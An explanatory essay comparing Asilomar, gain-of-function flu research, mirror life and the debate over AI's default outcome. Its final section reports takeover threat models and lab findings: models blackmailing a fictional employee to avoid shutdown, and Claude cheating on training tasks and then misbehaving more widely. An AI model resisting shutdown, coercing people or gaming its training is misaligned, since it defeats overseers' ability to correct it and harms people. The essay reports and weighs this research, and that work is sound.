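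On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up regulating them. Fredrickson thinks this made the participants more determined to reach their own agreement. They approved the organisers' statement the next day. Only four or five participants voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

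*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the central rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
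| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA or random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Transferring genes that could make a dangerous microbe worse | Airlocks, showers on leaving, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
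| Too serious for now | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, or toxin genes; growing over 10 litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product | Wait |

The organisers called these assignments provisional. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. This put the burden of proof on the experimenter, but the burden varied with the experiment, whereas a moratorium applies equally to everything it covers.

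The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The volume of a culture mattered partly because a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so even at the EK2 rate about 10,000 might survive a spill.

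Other countries adopted similar rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with an important role in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

### The dispute in Cambridge

The people who lived near the laboratories had played no part in any of this. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about it in a local newspaper and called public hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that Vellucci turned a question of national research policy into one of city public health, over which Cambridge had wide legal powers.

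The city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, among them physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No experiment could have met a literal reading of that standard, but in January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council agreed and banned only P4 work.

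The delay and the extra rules disrupted some scientists' work. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready, and David Baltimore of MIT, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some of his gene-cloning work to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare.

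Companies came to like the local rules. When Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the argument there was over, while it was still unclear what neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on nearby Somerville, which had no ordinance, after residents protested. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. The firms came mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules may have contributed little to the cluster, but they clearly did not prevent it.

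### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The NIH did not substantially relax its restrictions until the end of 1978. By then scientists knew much more about E. coli K-12. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that there was no serious danger that recombinant DNA would turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must colonise the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and K-12 had lost much of this ability over decades in laboratories. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama who had initially argued for tighter restrictions, bred a weakened strain that needed nutrients it could rarely find outside the laboratory.

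Basic research supplied another reason. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this editing, so bacteria given a random piece of mammal DNA were unlikely to produce a working mammal protein.

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. In experiments published in 1979, researchers at the NIH put its DNA into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice with polyoma. Injections of a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies did infect some of them, but far less readily than polyoma itself. The results made the kind of transfer Pollack had originally feared look much less likely, but did not prove it impossible.

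This test needed maximum containment under the rules it was meant to inform. Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". A stricter moratorium that also covered risk research could have lasted indefinitely, because nobody could have gathered the evidence needed to end it.

Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics*, a history of the regulations, treats the Falmouth meeting and others like it as part of a "politics of risk assessment". One reason to take this view seriously is that the specialists had answered a fairly narrow question. Evidence that K-12 will not start an epidemic does not show that other microbes are safe or that laboratory workers face no risk. Still, most of the research used K-12, so the specialists' answer applied to much of it.

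### Why the moratorium held, and what it cost

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Scientists gave up little by complying, since it covered two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another, as the virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). He contrasted this with how widespread the tools are now. An academic who broke the moratorium would also have gained little, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) adds that the scientists were accepting responsibility in front of witnesses.

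Once the guidelines replaced the moratorium, the NIH could enforce them through its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and the NIH restricted his funding. The NIH could not use this threat against private companies, but they followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

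Commercial interest had begun by 1975 but was still small. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recounts that a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked self-serving if this had come out. Within a few years, companies had investors waiting for results, and a voluntary halt would have been much harder to arrange.

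LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines together set research back by two or three years at most. The delay mattered because the technique later produced human insulin and new vaccines. He blamed much of it on the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines, which made any proposed change look like a breach. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm and organise Asilomar, thought the rules were loosening too slowly.

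### Whether the fear was mistaken

By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, researchers had done "literally millions" of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. If each experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, the chance of no outbreak in three million experiments would be about 5%. An epidemic would have been noticed, though a small rise in cancer could have been missed.

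The early record cannot show whether the experiments were harmless or containment stopped the harmful ones. The later record is more informative, because the NIH relaxed the precautions in steps and nothing went wrong. Most of the experiments now need no special regulation, and some high schools do them in class. Containment cannot explain their safety, so the original fear about ordinary work with E. coli was very probably mistaken. We cannot conclude the same about the most dangerous germs, because work with them stayed under strict control.

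Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the fears of 1975 were "greatly overstated", yet they consider Asilomar a success. Both judgements can be right, because nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the risk and a short halt would do little harm. In a 1977 television interview described in Distillations, while the political fight was going on, Berg said that raising the alarm had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

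### What Asilomar left out

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch's *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025), observed that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Participants discussed how to do the experiments safely, but not what the research should be used for. Berg and Singer reply that the omission was deliberate, because time was short and uses such as altering human genes seemed remote. That is a reasonable excuse for a meeting of three and a half days, but it does not explain why the organisers held no formal discussion of a letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted the public to take part in the decision.

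The omission of weapons was more serious. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, was about to take effect, and the matter seemed settled. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. The Convention had no inspection system, and rules for preventing accidents could not stop a government that wanted dangerous microbes. The moratorium may have been universal among scientists who published their work, but nobody could check whether others observed it.

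About 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Rice Magazine), Luis Campos, the historian who led the event with the biologist Drew Endy, described three readings of the original meeting: a model of responsible science, a needless obstacle to research, and an elite gathering that shut out the public. Benjamin Hurlbut supports the third reading in an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, arguing that scientific self-regulation protected researchers' freedom in the short run but produced "reactive distrust". Events in Cambridge partly support him, since residents objected most strongly when they found that others had already decided for them, and protests faded once the city had its own rules.

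The 2025 organisers invited more young researchers, social scientists and people from poorer countries, and put weapons on the agenda. With so many subjects, the participants could not agree on one set of rules as their predecessors had. Instead they published 27 appeals, each needing support from only about a tenth of them. Several concerned risks that may call for more than laboratory containment, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The organisers had also listed experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but Cobb reports that the participants hardly discussed these.

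## Engineered pathogens and mirror life: restraint before the evidence

Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules because they could test the danger in small steps, using weakened bacteria and mice. Nobody can fully test whether a new virus would spread around the world without releasing it, and the same problem applies to mirror life. People have had to decide how far to restrict both kinds of research without the sort of evidence that settled the recombinant DNA dispute. They have argued about the viruses since 2011, but most people who have spoken publicly about mirror life soon agreed that nobody should build it.

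### The bird flu experiments of 2011

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new abilities. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people.

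An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad, on the grounds that it contained dual-use knowledge. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the experiments resumed in January 2013, a month before the American government published new rules. The halt lasted longer than the moratorium of 1974 but produced no agreed international standard like the one from Asilomar.

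### Preparedness against accident and misuse

Supporters of the research point out that flu viruses mutate constantly in birds and farm animals, whatever scientists do. If researchers know which changes would let a virus spread between people, health officials can look for those changes in the wild and start work on a vaccine sooner. The results already have official uses. *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*, which Fouchier co-wrote with Belser, Barclay and others, notes that the United States and the World Health Organization both consider spread between ferrets when they rate the pandemic risk of an animal flu strain.

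The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the most persistent critic, doubts that this helps much. In Scientific American in January 2015, he argued that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes in ways that scientists barely understand, and that their methods had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. Ferrets are also imperfect substitutes for people. Buhnerkempe's *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* studies this problem. A virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people, which would make the experiment less dangerous than critics fear but also less informative than supporters hope.

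Critics worry most about accidents. In the summer of 2014, Americans learned that government laboratories had mishandled live anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and left vials of smallpox in a storeroom for decades. That July, in a statement quoted by ZNetwork, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group warned that accidents with newly created pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns". People have very probably caused a pandemic before. The flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory freezer, through an accident or a vaccine trial.

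Inglesby and Relman (2016) pointed out in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately* that deliberate misuse has received less attention. Better safety equipment does little to prevent it. The risk of an accident ends when a laboratory stops working with the virus, but anyone with the necessary skill can use a published method for as long as copies exist.

### Why the risk estimates differ so much

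Both sides tried to calculate the risk of an accident. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected in a year by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied with a calculation for his own laboratory.

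| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker | 0.2% per laboratory per year, from American accident records | Far lower, because of his laboratory's safeguards |
| Wide spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | Far lower, because staff are vaccinated and can be isolated |
| Result for one laboratory | A pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than one escape in 33 billion years |

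The results differ by a factor of at least three million. Most of the gap comes from what each side counted as relevant evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many high-containment laboratories and assumed Fouchier's was typical. Fouchier thought that record was barely relevant to his laboratory, where staff worked in pairs when handling animals and did all experiments inside closed cabinets. He also objected that the recorded infections did not involve viruses.

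In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that a record without accidents does not show that the risk is zero. Under a simple statistical rule, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* years of work, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, because a risk of that size has about a 5% chance of producing a clean record. A thousand laboratory-years without a viral infection would be compatible with a risk of 0.3% a year, which is higher than their own figure. They added that accidental infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories usually under-report them.

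Fouchier's number is also open to Ord's criticism of the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, that the reasoning itself may be wrong. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is valid only if they fail independently, and a badly run laboratory may neglect all of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is flawed and that, if it is, the true risk is one pandemic in 10,000 years. The overall risk is then at least one in a million a year, about 33,000 times his figure. Fouchier reasonably objects that laboratories differ, and a very good one might be ten or a hundred times safer than average. But no laboratory has a record that could support a figure of one in 33 billion.

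The number of deaths is uncertain too. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, depending mainly on how deadly the altered virus was. With their higher probability of a pandemic, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. If natural flu pandemics kill ten million people every 40 years, or 250,000 a year on average, research that cut the toll by 1% would save 2,500 lives a year. That would roughly offset the lowest estimate of expected deaths from a single laboratory and fall far short of the highest. Nobody has shown whether the research would actually cut deaths by 1%, 10% or not at all. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the research for the American government in 2016, mostly compared the risks of altered viruses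 with those of natural ones, because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities.

Experience has not settled the matter either. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would together have between a 1% and about a 10% chance of causing a pandemic. The most likely result would be no pandemic, as Fouchier would also predict.

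### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review proposals for experiments likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years, so critics thought funding agencies were sending it too few.

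The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject much more political. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American grants had supported work on bat coronaviruses, and others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, which Lipsitch gave an A minus for clarity (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The rules never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says that universities had prepared for them to start on 6 May 2025, but that President Trump ordered them revised or replaced the day before.

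Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread mortality "if left unrestricted." It suspended such research until a new policy was ready, which was due in about four months. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

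The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could also seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening vaccine protection and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might lead to one of them goes to a new independent panel, which must judge whether it falls outside the ban. The policy can apply to any pathogen, unlike earlier rules, which mostly applied to listed ones.

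The burden of proof now falls on scientists, who must declare in writing whether their work could be dangerous, keep checking as it proceeds, and stop and report within 24 hours if it may have become dangerous. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise an unexpected result. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objects that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, describes her objection and adds that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

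ASM (2026), the American society for microbiologists, calls the boundary between banned research and research that needs review ambiguous. The policy's wording supports this complaint. The United States Government writes that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet adds in a footnote that readers should weigh its possible contribution to medicines and vaccines. Even Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter rules for over a decade, thinks the policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

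In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. That is a good answer to the risk of accidents, but it does not address misuse. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the panel exists and the agency has published detailed guidance. The policy allowed 90 days for the panel and 120 days for the guidance.

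The ban also has large gaps. It covers federal funding, but the government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Other countries make their own decisions. In *Beyond Fauci*, Patnaik (2026) describes oversight as overwhelmingly national and fragmented, although a pandemic that began in one country would spread to others.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. AAI (2025), an American association of immunologists, explains that chemists have already made mirror proteins and carbohydrates, which are not alive. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror molecules and could reproduce.

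In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which warned against creating mirror life. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had been working towards mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala. Those working on mirror cells had been motivated by curiosity and the hope of useful products, but changed their minds after discussing the risks with immunologists and ecologists.

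They argue that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. An immune system recognises a microbe largely by the shapes of its molecules and uses enzymes to cut up its proteins, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes for this. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also struggle to attack them. Mirror bacteria could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so the bacteria would not necessarily starve. If they survived outdoors, they could keep spreading, and nobody would have a way to remove them. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the 300-page technical study behind the warning predicted that mirror bacteria would cause fatal infections in humans and "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to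 extinction".

This argument for catastrophe by default has two steps. First, ordinary science would lead to a mirror bacterium, because each component is interesting or useful on its own. Ordinary laboratory safety would then have to prevent every escape and misuse forever. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that the first step could take 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, and quotes Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, as saying it is "probably quite some ways off". These estimates leave time to act, but they also make it easy for governments to wait.

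### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

The warning rests on inference from biology, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. A mirror bacterium built in a laboratory might be too weak to compete in soil or in a human body, and immune systems might recognise more of it than the scientists expect. Researchers can test parts of the argument with lifeless mirror molecules, for example by checking whether immune cells react to them. Such tests could weaken the case for danger considerably, but they could not show that a complete organism would be harmless in every ecosystem.

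The sceptical essay *Mirror Life* argues that scientists and the public have repeatedly called for bans on new biology, but the disasters never arrived and the benefits did. It says that a ban now would confuse a speculative future with the present, and it favours safeguards that grow with the science. Recombinant DNA fits the historical pattern but is a weak precedent for mirror life, because a mistake with a weakened gut bacterium would probably have been small, whereas one with a self-sustaining mirror bacterium might be impossible to undo.

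A more practical worry concerns useful chemistry. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which could make them good drugs. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, list hopes for the bacteria themselves, including more stable medicines and long-term information storage. One of the scientists behind the warning told Stanford University (2024) that the warning might add to public fear of biotechnology. He thinks the field's future includes routinely building whole cells.

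### The limits proposed by 2026

Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror life, but leaves open what would count as a convincing demonstration. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in the same article, was disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately.

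According to ECOticias, two funders of research, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out paying for attempts to make a mirror organism. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers noted that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, and called for a global forum to agree on red lines. The Carnegie Endowment had proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

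The United States has gone furthest in restricting mirror life. A footnote in its July 2026 policy counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as one way of making a biological agent more harmful, which makes such work ineligible for federal funding. The footnote does not mention mirror molecules, so most existing research is unaffected. When *Science* reported on the policy, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and some scientists considered even the funding ban premature.

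### Why agreement came more easily on mirror life

Most of the difference comes from how much each restriction requires people to give up. The American rules on pathogens stopped experiments already under way in purpose-built laboratories, whose staff and doctoral students depended on the grants. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and no company earns money from mirror organisms. A few scientists had planned careers around making one, but several of them signed the warning, which also made it hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders who disliked biotechnology.

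The benefits of mirror-life research are also easier to separate from the danger than those of flu research. Chemists can make small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so a ban on the organism would leave most of the promising drugs available. Flu researchers say they have no equally good substitute for experiments that test whether a virus could become transmissible, although their critics disagree.

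With the figures from the first worked example, a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, a ban is better than no regulation only if the chance of disaster is above about 9%. If a ban would sacrifice a benefit of only 5, because people can get the rest in other ways, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the warning is probably wrong can therefore still support a ban on mirror bacteria. The broad agreement is evidence that scientists see little to lose from restraint, but much weaker evidence that they share the same belief about the default outcome.

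Agreement on restraint may not last if restraint means giving up more benefits. ECOticias quotes the journalist Mark Peplow as finding that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be risky, but that there is "broad debate" about limits on research that stops short of them. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery with which cells make proteins. It could produce large mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. A National Academies workshop considered how to govern such milestones. A limit that applies only to making a mirror cell would barely affect chemists' work, but would leave very little time to stop a laboratory that decides to take the last step. An earlier limit would be safer, but would rule out some of the medicines that made the research attractive.

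## The dispute over whether AI turns out well by default

Scientists could agree not to build mirror bacteria partly because they would lose little under a ban. Restraint on AI would mean giving up much more, since companies already sell it, millions of people use it at work, and many expect it to speed up medicine and science. Beliefs about AI's default outcome range from near-certain extinction to great benefits as long as no one interferes.

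Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at everything, including science and military strategy. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and a system is misaligned if it pursues other aims.

### Extinction as the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied alignment for two decades, makes the bluntest case for catastrophe by default. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. MIRI's research leaders put its probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Their argument has four premises:

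1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI can help to improve AI, which speeds up the next improvement.
2. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently. It would keep steering events towards some outcome despite obstacles, as a chess program steers towards checkmate, and would not need feelings to do so. MIRI thinks this is essentially the same ability as solving long, difficult problems, which is what AI companies are trying to build.
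3. The goals would be the wrong ones. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well, which may leave it with aims that merely went along with high scores in training. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but what people acquired was a taste for sweet and fatty food, which guided them well until someone invented junk food.
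4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. MIRI compares the least that such a system could do to a nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times human speed.

MIRI thinks trial and error stops working once a system can take over, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure. It also thinks tests on weaker systems help little, since they can't show what a system would do if it had a real chance of seizing power. MIRI therefore wants an international "off switch" for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Governments would track the specialised chips, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and prepare to shut it down. Development would resume only when scientists agreed they could do it safely, which might take generations.

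This argument reaches 90% only if each premise has a probability of about 97%, given the earlier ones. At 80% each, the result is 41%, which is still alarmingly high. The third premise is the weakest. It is well established that training can produce unintended aims, but MIRI needs the stronger claim that it almost certainly will, and that the error will be fatal. MIRI replies that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival. This would support its claim if training picked goals at random, but training on human writing and human ratings does not.

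### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the most developed reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology in their sense can still have large effects. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

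"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. A method can improve suddenly, but organisations change slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to become much more productive, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, had looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

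Narayanan and Kapoor also rely mainly on slow adoption to answer the fear of misaligned AI. They argue that organisations hand a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its makers will redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Carelessness can also hurt a company in the market. Waymo tested its self-driving cars cautiously and now leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this worked less well for social media, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

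They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Unlike measuring an asteroid, studying powerful AI systems can increase the risk, because researchers learn about them partly by building them.

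They favour resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm from any source, for example by securing power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it fails everywhere once someone gets round it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later commentary, adds that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. The default they describe therefore includes active governments and a great deal of existing law.

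### Delay as the main danger

Some people in the technology industry go further and see restriction as the threat. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Earlier that year, he had argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will not develop a wish to kill them because it did not evolve in a struggle for survival. MIRI's argument does not depend on such a wish, because a system can protect what its goal requires without wanting to live, as a chess program does when it protects its king.

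The argument that delaying AI would lead to more deaths is harder to dismiss. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. But extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who think the risk is smaller than that, or that delay would not reduce it, have good reason to hurry.

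### Two views of an open outcome

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that AI goes wrong by default, but considers the danger serious enough to need laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, made up of 50 million AIs that can each outthink any Nobel laureate. He thinks they could probably take over the world if they chose to, and that nobody knows whether they would.

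He objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, people who build AI keep finding that neat theories about its behaviour are wrong. Models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and later training seems to select among these characters more than it creates a single new goal. He fears instead that training is so complicated that it can go wrong in many hidden ways, some of which could make a model persistently destructive for reasons nobody foresaw. He wants developers to train good character into their models, examine the models' inner workings and publish the problems they find. He would start with transparency laws and make the rules stricter if evidence of danger grows.

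The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than he is. Amodei had written that they assume an AI obsessed with one narrow goal. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a system whose goals are paperclips and staples needs resources just as much as one whose only goal is paperclips. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the point about a single goal but not Amodei's other doubt, whether models will pursue any set of goals so relentlessly.

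Mowshowitz also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who says Amodei reverses the burden of proof by asking for definitive evidence that AI will destroy the world. But Amodei thinks a credible risk is enough to justify large costs for his own company, and wants stronger evidence only before the law imposes costs on firms that doubt the danger. A company that profits from building AI has an interest in that distinction, though democracies usually treat new industries this way too.

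Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the choice between speeding up and slowing down is too crude. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed accelerating technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as cleaner indoor air against epidemics and software that is provably free of certain faults. If defence is easy, people can be safe without a powerful authority watching everyone, which is part of Bostrom's remedy. In January 2025 he added an emergency fallback, similar to MIRI's off switch, that would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

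### Whether failures give warning

Developers had found many failures in their models by early 2026. In one laboratory test, models from Anthropic and its main competitors sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was about to shut them down. In another experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat on training tasks but left cheating possible. Claude cheated, then misbehaved in unrelated ways, as though it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers fixed the unrelated misbehavior by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them find faults in the tasks.

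This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that problems will show up early and engineers will correct them. It fits Amodei's account of hidden traps at least as well, since few people would have predicted either the problem or the fix.

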